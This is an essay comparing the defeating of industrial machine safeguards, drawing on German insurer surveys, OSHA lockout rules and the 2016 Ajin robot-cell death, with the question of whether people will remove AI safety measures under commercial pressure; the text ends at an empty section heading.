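# Bypassed robot safeguards as a precedent for removing AI safety measures under pressure

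## Machine safeguards, AI safety measures and what a precedent can show

A machine safeguard is a guard, device or required procedure that keeps people away from a machine's dangerous movement. Workers and firms have long disabled or skipped safeguards that slow production. Safety engineers call deliberately making a safeguard ineffective "defeating" it. The people who build and use artificial intelligence face a choice that looks similar. An AI safety measure is any step taken to prevent harm, whether in an AI system, around it or before its release, including a company's published commitments. Many of these measures slow work, cost money or limit capability, and somebody usually has the power to remove them. The factory record is longer than the AI record, but whether it is a good guide to AI depends on the details of both, beginning with what a safeguard does.

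### The robot cell

A robot cell is a fenced area where industrial robots work and which people may enter only once the robots are safe. The fence is needed because a robot arm can move fast and with great force through a space much larger than its base, and its next move can surprise people working beside it. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, robot programs often contain movements so rare that nobody expects them.

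OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), which the agency has since archived, describes a plain version of the fence. Nobody can get through, over, under or around it while the gate is shut. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. To restart the robot, a person has to shut the gate and then work a control switch outside the fence. Some cells also have a light curtain across the entrance. *Machine safeguarding for robotics*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, explains that the curtain consists of infrared beams. When something blocks a beam, the control circuit sends the robot a stop signal.

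This works well as long as the robot runs and people stay out. But robots jam, drop parts and need new programs, and then people go in. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than in normal operation. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, describes the death of a die-casting operator in the United States in July 1984. He had fifteen years in the trade and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He walked into the range of a working robot, presumably to clear scrap metal off the floor, and the back end of the machine pinned him against a steel pole.

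That robot was running, but a stopped robot can be just as dangerous because it may still have power and move again when it receives a signal. In one accident in the OSHA manual, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light sensor clean while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. Somebody else may also start the machine, as when an employee accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot. Energy can also stay in the system after a stop. The OSHA guidelines of 1987 list a case in which an emergency stop delayed the venting of compressed air, and when the robot came out of the stop, its arm jumped and jammed the operator's thumb. Some robots that share their space with workers are designed to keep their motors powered during a stop so that work can resume sooner.

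Lockout deals with all of these. Under the federal rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the worker shuts the machine down, cuts it off from every energy source with devices such as circuit breakers or valves, and locks each device. Push buttons and selector switches do not count as cutting off the energy. The worker then releases any stored energy and checks that none remains before starting work. When a crew goes in, each member adds a personal lock. Normally only the person who fitted a lock may remove it, so nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is still inside.

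Opening an interlocked gate is quicker than locking out a robot, and there are disputes over when it is enough. In ISHN's *OSHA question* (2000), a reader asks whether interlocked guards make lockout unnecessary during maintenance. The reply is that they are sufficient only for minor servicing during normal production. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* describes a case in which opening the gate turned the robots off without isolating their energy. An employee went in, as was usual at that plant, and worked a jammed robot arm loose. This tripped an electric eye, and the robot arm cycled, struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease. The employer argued that the open gate made lockout unnecessary. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, from the automation industry's trade association, A3, describes a standing controversy over what lockout is and when a robot needs it.

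### Four kinds of AI safety measure

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models or agents. Large language models are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions and write code. Agents are language models that can use other software to carry out tasks.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions on making nerve gas. The training takes work, and the model may also refuse a chemistry student's harmless question.

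A second kind of measure operates outside the model while it works. For example, an agent may use a permission prompt to ask its user to approve an action, such as deleting a folder, before carrying it out. Filters that scan questions and answers are another example. These measures use computing power and add waiting time, and prompts also require a person's attention, possibly dozens of times a day.

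Before releasing a new model, a developer might give specialists several weeks to test whether it can help a beginner break into a computer network. The developer has to pay for salaries and computing time, but if a competitor is about to launch, the delay probably hurts more than those expenses.

The last kind is the company commitment. Some developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and protections a model needs before further training or release. A company gives up almost nothing by publishing these rules until a model reaches the level of danger they describe and following them would delay or prevent a launch.

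A measure's safety tax is the capability, speed or money that people give up because the measure is in place. Measures differ in who bears this tax and who can remove the measure. A user can often turn off a permission prompt with one setting. Undoing a model's training takes more skill and usually requires access to the model's inner workings. The developer can change all four measures.

### Devices and procedures, removal and replacement

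People can get round a safeguard either by disabling a device or by skipping a procedure. *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, includes a photograph of a disabled device, a safety door switch that someone has bypassed with a spare actuator, the matching part that normally sits on the door. An example of skipping a procedure is climbing into the robot cell without fitting a lock.

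The spare actuator stays in place until somebody removes it. It endangers everyone who comes through that door, including people who don't know it is there, but an inspector can find it. A skipped lockout mainly endangers the person who skips it. It lasts for one visit and leaves nothing for an inspector to find, and whoever makes the next visit has to decide again whether to lock out. Manufacturers can also do more to prevent people from bypassing devices than from skipping procedures. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, recommends coded switches, which are harder to bypass, and control software that checks whether a machine's signals are plausible. Procedures depend more on supervision, which is one reason to prefer engineered protection where it is available, as OSHA generally does.

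AI safety measures include both procedures and safeguards that resemble devices, and evidence about one kind is weak evidence about the other. A user who turns off all permission prompts has disabled something like a device, and they stay off, while a developer that cuts a test short to meet a launch date has skipped a procedure.

The other distinction is between removal and replacement. Removal means switching off, loosening or waiving an AI safety measure without putting an equally protective one in its place. Replacement means exchanging it for another that somebody claims is at least as protective and less burdensome. Such claims can be wrong, a problem the OSHA lockout rule has had to deal with. A tag is a warning label that hangs where the lock would go. It is less trouble than a lock but holds nothing shut, and OSHA warns in the rule that tags can create a false sense of security.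 The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on an employer who wants to use a tag where a lock would fit. The employer must show that the tag system is equally safe, with extra steps such as taking the handle off a valve.

A developer might relax a model's refusal training because a new filter catches the same requests. That may be a real improvement, but until someone has compared the two safeguards, calling the filter a replacement relies on the developer's word. The distinction matters because a series of true replacements would be ordinary engineering progress, and counting them as removals would make the factory pattern appear where it doesn't exist.

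### When a precedent carries weight

An argument from precedent is a kind of argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: if two things are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, then the second plausibly has it too. Here the first thing is the machine safeguard, the second is the AI safety measure, and the further feature is that people remove the burdensome ones.

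Counting resemblances does not show whether such an argument is sound. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

Courts face this problem in practice. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle, which she had had no chance to examine. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the outcomes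 depended on the chance to inspect rather than on that likeness.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, turned this into a test in 1966. She separated the resemblances between two cases from the connections among features within each case. For the argument to hold, the connections in the known case must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause works in the new case. The argument fails if an essential part of the cause turns out to be missing from the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this test as a little too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no cause connecting those properties to attraction by pointed rods.

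Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for Franklin's case. It requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the one to be predicted. It also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. No formula determines when these conditions are met, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogy has no universal logic. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. Calling a permission prompt a gate may help someone picture it, but predicting that users will bypass the prompt as they would a physical gate requires the causes to match.

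A shared feature can count against the conclusion of an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which led one scientist to suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but cold hinders life, so the analogy supports life on Mars today less strongly. A comparison of factories and AI companies should therefore establish whether each similarity or difference makes the removal of AI safety measures more or less likely.

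Some analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, while others make it more likely to be true. The record of bypassed machine safeguards is enough to justify investigating whether people will remove AI safety measures under pressure. Whether it is also evidence that they will do so depends on why people bypassed the machine safeguards.

### Five causes to check

The literature on defeating safeguards points to five factors. The first is how much a safeguard hinders the person who works with it. KAN blames safeguards that restrict the worker's view or pace, and machines that nobody can set up or troubleshoot with the safeguards on. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), a since-withdrawn amendment to the international standard on interlocks, also attributed defeating mainly to poor machine design. If AI follows the same pattern, the measures with the highest safety tax are likely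 to be removed first.

However burdensome a safeguard is, it stays in place unless somebody has the power to remove it. In a factory, that person is often the worker at the machine, who keeps a spare actuator in a drawer. For AI, it may be a user, an engineer or a chief executive, depending on the measure.

KAN reports that companies tolerate the defeating of safeguards and in some cases encourage it. In a German survey of safety professionals, defeating was more frequent where management tolerated it. This correlation is based on respondents' judgments and doesn't show whether the tolerance or the defeating came first.

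The fourth is a lack of feedback. According to KAN, workers often badly underestimate the danger of a defeated safeguard. A likely reason is that the jam usually clears, the robot stays still and the job is done ten minutes sooner. The OSHA manual names over-familiarity as the most common problem. For AI, the question is whether the person who drops a safety measure ever learns what harm followed.

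The fifth, outside enforcement, has the opposite effect. German law requires workers to use protective devices as intended, and the EU's Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The current interlock standard, ISO 14119:2024, includes guidance on making people less likely to bypass interlocks.

On the pessimistic reading, AI safety measures that reduce speed or capability will be bypassed or dropped, like the tricked door switch. The strongest evidence against this would be measures with a high safety tax that lasted for years under commercial pressure although their owners were free to drop them. Users who left their permission prompts on would also count against it. If developers dropped measures with a low safety tax as often as those with a high one, something other than the tax would be at work. If independent tests showed that the substitutes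 protected equally well, the changes would not count as removals. A measure that survived only because a regulator insisted on it would still fit the mechanism, as a case of the fifth cause holding back the other four.

The factory record is also better than accident reports alone suggest. Safety experts cited by DGUV estimate that people tamper with the safeguards on a quarter of all machines, which leaves three quarters untouched. Investigators write about safeguards that someone bypassed but have little reason to write about those that workers used as usual. News about AI companies probably has the same bias, so any count of the safety measures they have dropped needs a count of those they have kept.

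## How often machine safeguards are defeated, and for which tasks

The estimate that people tamper with the safeguards on a quarter of all machines comes from a questionnaire. Nobody has counted the machines, and an accurate count would be difficult because a worker who hears that an inspector is coming can usually restore a bypassed switch quickly. In 2004 and again between 2020 and 2022, German accident insurers instead collected the opinions of people who work around machines. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls the 2004 study the only systematic one on the subject.

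### The 37% figure

The insurers' accident statistics did not record whether anyone had defeated a safeguard, so the insurers set up a research project. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues reported its results in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). According to the full German text, available online from DGUV, the team considered inspecting every firm but used two questionnaires instead, because the metalworking insurers alone had about 133,000 members.

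The general questionnaire went to the insurers' inspectors and to people on safety courses. The team received 940 completed forms, about 65% from inspectors or safety professionals and the rest from other course participants, so the usual description, "about 1,000 experts", slightly overstates the sample. Inspectors filled in the special questionnaire for individual machines when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or someone in the firm pointed one out. The 202 machines they recorded were mostly machining centres, lathes, presses and milling machines, and only five were robots or robot systems. Because every machine in this sample had a defeated safeguard, the data can show how and why people defeat safeguards but not how often.

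The 37% comes from the general questionnaire, which is reproduced in an appendix on DGUV's website. It asked respondents what percentage of the safeguards on machines they thought were permanently defeated, and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%. KAN correctly reports this as around 37% of protective devices. A press release on DGUV's website mistakenly applies the figure to machines, giving it as "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". "At least" is also wrong, because the figure is an average of opinions that differed widely.

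Any comparison of defeat rates depends on whether they count machines or safeguards. If a worker bypasses one of a press's four safeguards, a quarter of its safeguards are defeated, but a count of machines includes the whole press. If machines have roughly equal numbers of safeguards, the share of machines with at least one defeated safeguard cannot be lower than the share of safeguards defeated, and it is probably higher.

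### From 37% to 27%

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, just under 70% of whom were safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were permanently defeated on 10% of the machines in their firms and temporarily defeated on another 17.2%, a total of 27.2%. The drop from 37% is not good evidence of progress, because the two figures differ in almost everything except their subject.

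| | 2004 questionnaire | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Sectors | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Respondents | 940, through safety courses and inspectorates | 839, through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

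The change in sectors surveyed could by itself explain the drop. In the later survey, respondents from wood and metal firms put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 39.6%. Estimates were lower in the chemical and raw materials industry (22.4%) and in energy, textiles, electrical goods and media (23.6%). The 2004 questionnaire did not cover these lower-scoring sectors, which bring down the later survey's overall average.

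The difference between 37% and 39.6% is not evidence of a rise. The later figure includes woodworking, and it counts machines, which probably makes it higher than a count of safeguards would be. The average also depends on who responds. In 2004 the firms' own safety professionals estimated that about 32% of safeguards were defeated, while inspectors estimated about 38%, so a survey that recruits more of one group will get a different average even if the actual rate hasn't changed.

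DGUV also asked respondents whether defeating had become more or less common over the past ten years. Of the respondents, 57.3% thought it had become less common, 18.5% thought it had become more common and the rest saw no change. This question avoids the problems of unit and sector because each person uses the same basis for both periods. But the answers rely on memory, and only 71.2% of respondents had more than ten years' professional experience. Many were also judging the success of their own work. Defeating may have declined even in metalworking, because the share of machines affected there in 2004 may have been well above 37%, but the surveys cannot show whether it did.

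The overall level is also uncertain. Each respondent's estimate counts equally in the average, whether it covers a workshop with ten machines or a car plant with thousands. DGUV advertised the survey publicly and people chose whether to answer, so those who had often seen safeguards defeated may have been more likely to take part, which would push the estimate up. But safety officers will miss many bypasses that last only a quarter of an hour, which would push it down. The figures show that defeating safeguards is common, but they don't support a precise percentage.

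### Tasks that invite defeating

Respondents in the later survey said people most often defeat safeguards to clear faults (63.3%), set up and adjust machines (52.1%) and make repairs (51.1%). All three tasks require a person to get close to the machine, and often to watch it move. The 2004 respondents, who could tick three of fifteen kinds of work, gave similar answers. About 45% ticked faults on the machine, 40% setup and 35% faults in the flow of work. Only 15% ticked automatic operation, in which the machine runs by itself.

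The 202 inspected machines match this ranking less closely. Setup was mentioned 101 times and automatic operation 100 times, while the two kinds of fault clearance were mentioned 23 and 32 times. Apfeld and colleagues point out that faults usually occur during automatic operation, so the categories overlap. Another likely reason for the low fault-clearance counts is that clearing a fault may take only minutes, so an inspector rarely sees it, while a switch bypassed for setup may still be bypassed a month later.

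Safeguards often seem to stay defeated after the task is done. In 69% of the cases, nobody had restored the safeguard for automatic operation, although about 90% of the bypasses would have been quick to undo. The workers' estimates suggest why. They thought that clearing a fault would take 59% longer on average with the safeguard in place, and that defeating it had taken about 12 minutes. If their estimates for fault clearance left out those 12 minutes, defeating a safeguard for a single fault saves time only when the fault takes more than about 20 minutes to clear with the safeguard defeated. A bypass that stays in place saves time at every later fault without further work. This arithmetic is rough because only 68 people answered the question about fault clearance, and their answers ranged from zero to 600%.

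Respondents to the general questionnaire most often cited loss of time as the reason for defeating safeguards. About 43% of the reasons they listed concerned working faster, producing more or being under time pressure. On the inspected machines, however, the worst hindrance was to the worker's view of the tool or workpiece, which scored 2.6 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Slower work scored 2.0, about the same as interruptions to the process. These scores are moderate, even though people had defeated the safeguards. Nobody rated the safeguards that workers had left alone, so the scores are not evidence that defeated safeguards hinder work more than intact ones do.

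On 30 to 40% of the inspected machines whose safeguards workers had defeated for automatic operation or setup, there was no safe way to do that work. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, treats this as a design fault and concludes that people will inevitably run such machines with defeated safeguards. But this design fault explains only a minority of the cases. On the other 60 to 70% of the machines, there was a safe way to do the work, though it was presumably slower or more awkward.

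Defeat rates also vary by type of safeguard. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a door with an interlock. The share was 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV attributes the lowest figure to these devices hindering work less. A light barrier, for example, lets the worker see the process and reach in without opening anything, but it is also harder to bypass than a door switch. On the inspected machines, workers could defeat about three quarters of the safeguards without much effort. By far the most common target was the mechanical position switch, which can be bypassed with a spare actuator, a wire bridge or a screwdriver. Hindrance and ease of defeat therefore explain the differences between devices equally well.

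British evidence points to the same tasks. The laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, studied why workers defeat interlocks on CNC machines, which are machine tools that follow a computer program. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* links defeating to setting up the machine, proving a new program, removing metal shavings and smoothing rough edges. Managers, supervisors and workers all felt that defeating was the norm. The study was small, and HSE warns that its findings may not hold for the whole engineering industry. Procter, in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, adds that the research was qualitative, so it provides explanations from people on the shop floor but no rate to compare with the German ones.

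If people treat AI safety measures the same way, they will turn them off mainly for awkward jobs, such as finding out why an agent keeps failing at a task. The measures may then stay off during ordinary work, where they would have caused little inconvenience.

### Superiors who know

Only 1.5% of respondents in the later survey thought it tolerable for anyone who knows the machine well to defeat a safeguard, and 81.4% thought nobody should tolerate it. But 50.7% knew of a case in their firm where a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and 16.9% could say there had been no such case.

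DGUV compared firms where superiors tolerated defeating safeguards, at least under some circumstances, with firms where they did not. Respondents from the tolerant firms estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% in the others. For permanent defeating, the estimates were 10.9% and 5.7%. Otto reports that the link between tolerance and defeating is statistically significant, but it does not show which came first, and firm size may explain part of it. Respondents in firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards, and 59.1% of these respondents knew of a superior who was aware of defeating. In large firms, the figures were 23.1% and 45%. Tolerance also cannot be the whole cause, because respondents estimated that more than a fifth of machines were affected even where superiors did not tolerate defeating.

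DGUV reports that 18.6% of respondents found defeating safeguards acceptable or tolerable in exceptional cases, and that all of them came from small firms. Only 14% of respondents came from small firms, so the claim about small firms cannot be right and should be disregarded.

Of the respondents from tolerant firms, 36.8% reported an accident caused by defeating a safeguard, against 17.9% of those from other firms. These figures are shares of respondents, although DGUV calls them accident rates. The survey asked whether such an accident had ever happened in the respondent's firm or any firm they supervised. One crushed finger twenty years ago therefore counts as much as an amputation every year, and a consultant who supervises thirty firms would answer yes if an accident had happened at any of them. An injury rate would require the number of injuries, the number of workers and a period of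 time, none of which the survey has. The respondents also selected themselves, and someone who remembers a bad accident has a reason to fill in a questionnaire about its cause. Some respondents may also have learned that a foreman knew about the defeated safeguard only because an accident was investigated, in which case the accident explains the report of tolerance and not the other way round.

Among the inspected machines, the firm tolerated defeating the safeguard in almost 60% of cases and expected workers to do it in about 14%. About 83% of the workers thought defeating safeguards benefited the firm. In 19 cases, manufacturers' service staff had shown people how to defeat the safeguard, and ten machines had arrived with the means to do it, such as a key or code.

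Inspectors and safety professionals also considered the defeated safeguards more dangerous than workers did, rating the danger at an average of 4.23, compared with 2.53 among workers, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Nearly 90% of the workers knew that they were working on a machine with a defeated safeguard, but only 7% felt unsafe. Apfeld and colleagues attribute this to the many days that pass without incident. They assume that the inspectors' rating is close to the truth. The machines' accident record gives this some support, with 27 accidents and 13 near misses on 202 machines, though the defeated safeguards did not necessarily cause all of them.

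### The incentive matrix, applied to a robot cell

The 2006 researchers wanted designers to find out where workers would be tempted to defeat safeguards before the machine reached the factory. Designers can do this with the incentive matrix, a form that rates how much a worker gains from defeating a safeguard in each task. It is linked to the interlock standard ISO 14119, and DGUV offers a version as a web application. The version on the safety company Pilz's *Stop manipulation* poster covers five operating modes (automatic operation, setup, test run, process monitoring and service) and rates the benefit of working without the safeguard as 0 (none), + (minor) or ++ (substantial). The benefits, such as a better view or fewer interruptions, are largely the hindrances from the 2004 questionnaire restated as gains.

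In a hypothetical robot cell, a robot lifts castings off a conveyor and places them in a fixture. Twice a shift, a casting sticks in the gripper and the cell stops. A worker at the car-parts maker Ajin in Alabama died in 2016 while clearing such a fault.

The person filling in the matrix first splits the fault into two tasks, freeing the stuck casting and finding out why castings stick. They then list each task under the operating mode in which people do it. Freeing the casting goes under service, and finding the cause goes under process monitoring because it means watching the gripper close.

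The next step in DGUV's procedure is to decide whether the worker can do each task without defeating the safeguard. The worker can free a casting by stopping the robot, locking out its energy sources, going in, pulling the casting loose, coming out, removing the lock and restarting the robot from outside, even if this takes ten minutes for half a minute's work. But the worker can't find the cause without defeating the safeguard, because that means watching the gripper close on a casting at normal speed. The fixture blocks the view from outside the fence, and opening the gate stops the robot. A single "no" is enough to class the machine as unsafe under the procedure, whatever the ratings for the benefits.

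The remaining entries are the ratings. For this cell they might look as follows.

| Entry | Freeing the casting | Finding the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Service | Process monitoring |
| Possible without defeating? | Yes | No |
| Faster work | ++ | ++ |
| Better view | 0 | ++ |
| Fewer interruptions | ++ | + |
| Shorter walks | + | + |
| Less physical effort | 0 | 0 |

With a spare actuator in the gate switch, the worker could walk in while the robot waits and save most of the ten minutes, so speed gets a ++. The view gets a 0 because, once inside, the worker can see a stuck casting well enough with or without the actuator. But the robot still has power, and pulling the casting out may trip the sensor it is waiting for. The ratings leave out this danger because they cover only what the worker gains.

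The designer then tries to remove the incentives. A camera beside the gripper would let people watch it at full speed from outside the fence. This changes the "no" to a "yes" and reduces the benefit of a better view to 0. For faults that require someone inside, the designer could add a mode that lets a trained person move the robot slowly with a hand-held control. A button outside the fence that opens the gripper over a tray would let the worker clear a stuck casting without entering the cell, and a better gripper would make castings stick less often. After each change, the designer fills in the matrix again.

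If some benefit remains, the designer has to make defeating the safeguard harder, for instance with coded switches. This step comes second because a tougher switch doesn't remove the ten minutes, so the worker still has a reason to look for a way round it. Tougher switches are still useful, though. DGUV's guide for manufacturers warns that people may defeat a safeguard even for a small benefit if doing so takes little time or material.

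The surveys show some limits of the matrix. A ++ means a substantial benefit each time, so the ratings alone don't distinguish a fault that occurs once a year from one that occurs hourly. They also don't account for a foreman who ignores the bypassing. The result also depends on who fills in the form. DGUV wants people who know the machine to do it and recommends that manufacturers involve the future operators, since a designer who has never had to free a casting at the end of a night shift may well enter a 0 where the worker would enter a ++.

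## A robot death after two years of warnings

The death of Regina Elsea left an unusually detailed record of work on one assembly line, because a security camera filmed the shift and a judge later reviewed the footage. On 18 June 2016 Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, where a sensor fault had stopped a machine. A robot started up and crushed her against another piece of equipment, and she died the next day. Elsea, her colleagues and two supervisors had skipped the lockout procedure, but there is no sign that anyone had disabled a safety device on the cell.

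The fullest account is *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* (2023), a decision by a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC). The commission is an independent federal body that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations.

### The minutes that lockout cost

Robots on Elsea's line welded dashboards for Hyundai and Kia. Operators routinely went into the cells to change worn welding tips and wipe dust off the sensors that detect parts. Ajin had a written seven-step procedure for this, with photographs. Operators had to put the robots on hold, switch the controls to manual, open the gate at the back of the cell and hang a personal lock on it. An interlock kept the robots off while the gate was open, and the lock kept the gate from closing. Everyone who went in had to add their own lock.

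One operator testified that changing tips took three to four minutes with lockout and one to two without. Another, Amber Meadows, said she went in through the front gate four or five times a day, for about 30 seconds each time. Lockout would therefore have taken an operator roughly ten extra minutes a shift.

That is little compared with how far behind the line was. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom* (2017), Elsea's team had a quota of 420 dashboard frames a shift and seldom made more than 350. Elsea worked 12-hour shifts, so the quota came to one frame every 1.7 minutes. At that rate, ten minutes is about six frames, while the team was usually at least 70 short. Even if five operators each lost ten minutes and the whole line stopped every time, the loss would be about 30 frames, less than half the shortfall. The team was also missing its quota even though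 its members often skipped lockout. People may skip a safeguard that isn't the main cause of a delay because they are behind and it is one of the few things they can cut.

### Three emails and an inspection

In October 2014 Ajin's general manager for human resources told other managers by email that employees were locking out improperly or not at all, and that some of the management "condones this practice". In November 2015 the safety manager called it "an ongoing issue that has not been addressed by management". On 5 May 2016 the safety manager wrote again that employees weren't following the procedure because nobody strictly enforced it. Elsea died six weeks later. Ajin admitted all of this in a plea agreement. The emails cover almost nineteen months, and the Department of Justice puts the period of lax enforcement at two years or more.

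The company's senior safety manager did hold a lockout training session in February 2016, and Meadows signed the attendance sheet, though she had forgotten it by the time of the trial. But the problem raised in the emails was that supervisors did nothing when people went in without a lock.

An OSHA inspector also walked through the plant in March 2016, with the plant manager and the senior safety manager, and saw no one skip lockout. Two operators later testified that workers had heard about his visit before he reached them. One recalled that everyone "scrambled to find their PPE" (protective equipment). The judge concluded that the June footage was more typical of how workers wore their protective sleeves than anything the inspector could have seen in March. The same is probably true of lockout. The inspector did find welding machines without guards, and OSHA cited Ajin for four of them.

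### The sixteen minutes before the accident

The footage lasts 71 minutes, and every cell entry the judge gives a time for falls in the sixteen minutes before the robot struck Elsea. Elsea walks past her supervisor into a cell without locking out. Four minutes later a colleague enters a cell the same way, and then Elsea enters another. A team leader does the same. The supervisor is working nearby and does not react to any of them.

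Then a machine in cell A900 stopped. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the team called maintenance and nobody came. Several workers and the assembly manager went in through the front gate, and the supervisor joined them. About half a minute later Elsea went in too, and within seconds the robot moved while she was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor. Bloomberg Businessweek says she lost patience and went in to clear the fault herself, but on the judge's timeline the two supervisors were already inside, so she was following their example.

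The supervisor testified that he had assumed the machine was locked out. Ajin's rule that everyone adds a lock exists so that nobody has to rely on that assumption. The supervisor conceded that a single lock on the open gate, placed by anyone who went in, would have kept the robot from starting. He also said he had never before seen anyone skip lockout, which the judge found unbelievable. The judge was struck by "how normalized the behavior" looked in the footage. Nobody hesitated at the gate or looked around to see whether a supervisor was watching.

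Some operators may not have had a lock to use. About 22 of the roughly 30 employees OSHA interviewed said Ajin had not given them one. The company's records showed that it had issued locks to some of these employees, but Meadows testified that locks ran short and that she had shared hers with a colleague. After the death, Ajin ordered several hundred locks.

### Penalties and the company's defence

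OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million in December 2016. Ajin contested them, and the case was on hold while the Department of Justice prosecuted the company. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the court ordered Ajin to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. The court also put the company on probation for three years, with weekly lockout inspections and an outside auditor.

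The commission's judge ruled in February 2023, more than six and a half years after the death. The penalties in the decision add up to the following totals.

| Charge | Proposed by OSHA | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout skipped by Elsea | $249,418 | $249,418 |
| Lockout skipped by eight other employees | $1,496,508 | $997,672 |
| Failure to provide locks | $124,709 | $0 |
| Unguarded welding machines | $623,545 | $62,355 |
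| Protective sleeves and welding screens | $21,557 | $22,270 |
| Total | $2,515,737 | $1,331,715 |

The judge cut the total penalty by almost half, but not because he approved of Ajin's lockout practice. He dismissed four of the lockout charges because the only evidence for them was notes from a telephone interview, which the worker had never signed, and a statement by a witness who did not appear. The evidence about who had a lock was too unclear to support the charge that depended on it. He reduced the penalties for the welding machines because the four citations after the March inspection might have led Ajin to believe in good faith that its other machines needed no guards.

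At the trial, Ajin did not deny that the people in the footage had skipped lockout. It argued that their violations belonged in a single charge, that footage from 18 June proved nothing about the day before, and that OSHA was biased against Korean-owned companies. The judge rejected all three arguments. He held that each entry without a lock was a separate act, and he found no evidence that OSHA had acted out of retaliation. In public, the company called the death a tragic accident and said it was retraining all its employees. It also fired an operator for entering a cell without locking out. She said she had commonly done this in front of her supervisor without a reprimand.

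### Pressure from the customers

David Michaels, then head of OSHA, partly blamed the carmakers. In OSHA's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), he claimed that Hyundai's and Kia's production targets were so high that their suppliers' employees often had to work six or seven days a week. He said Ajin appeared to have cut corners on safety to reduce its own costs in meeting the targets. He had travelled to Korea in 2015 to warn the two companies' top managers that their production policies were endangering workers at suppliers. A Hyundai spokesman told Bloomberg Businessweek that safety was a top priority at its Alabama operation and that the company required suppliers to comply with OSHA's standards.

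Michaels ran the agency that was bringing the case, and the judge did not need to decide why production was rushed. Better evidence of how such pressure works comes from Matsu, another Alabama supplier. Its general manager testified that Honda could have fined Matsu $20,000 for every minute that missing parts held up Honda's assembly line. Under such terms, a two-minute lockout could cost a supplier $40,000 if the customer was already waiting for the part, but almost nothing if the supplier had a day's stock in the warehouse. It is not known whether Ajin's contracts contained such a clause.

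Managers did disable safety devices in another case that also involved tight delivery deadlines. Safety News Alert's *OSHA case study* retells a talk by Jose Gonzalez, an OSHA official in Alabama, about an unnamed car-parts plant. Management had bypassed the devices that were supposed to stop the robots when someone opened the cell, and employees told Gonzalez they had been shown how to do it. Employees went in to clear jams before the robot brought the next part. The plant's customer kept few parts in stock, and both the plant manager and the safety manager told Gonzalez that the pressure came from the customer's deadlines. OSHA had inspected the plant seven times in four years before an employee's complaint brought it back in 2015. A robot had hit one worker, who suffered only a bruised arm.

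The customer later required all its suppliers to employ a safety professional on site and accept outside audits. Gonzalez credits such agreements with a drop in deaths, injuries and complaints, but he gives no figures, and OSHA was running an enforcement campaign in the same industry at the time.

### Normalisation of deviance

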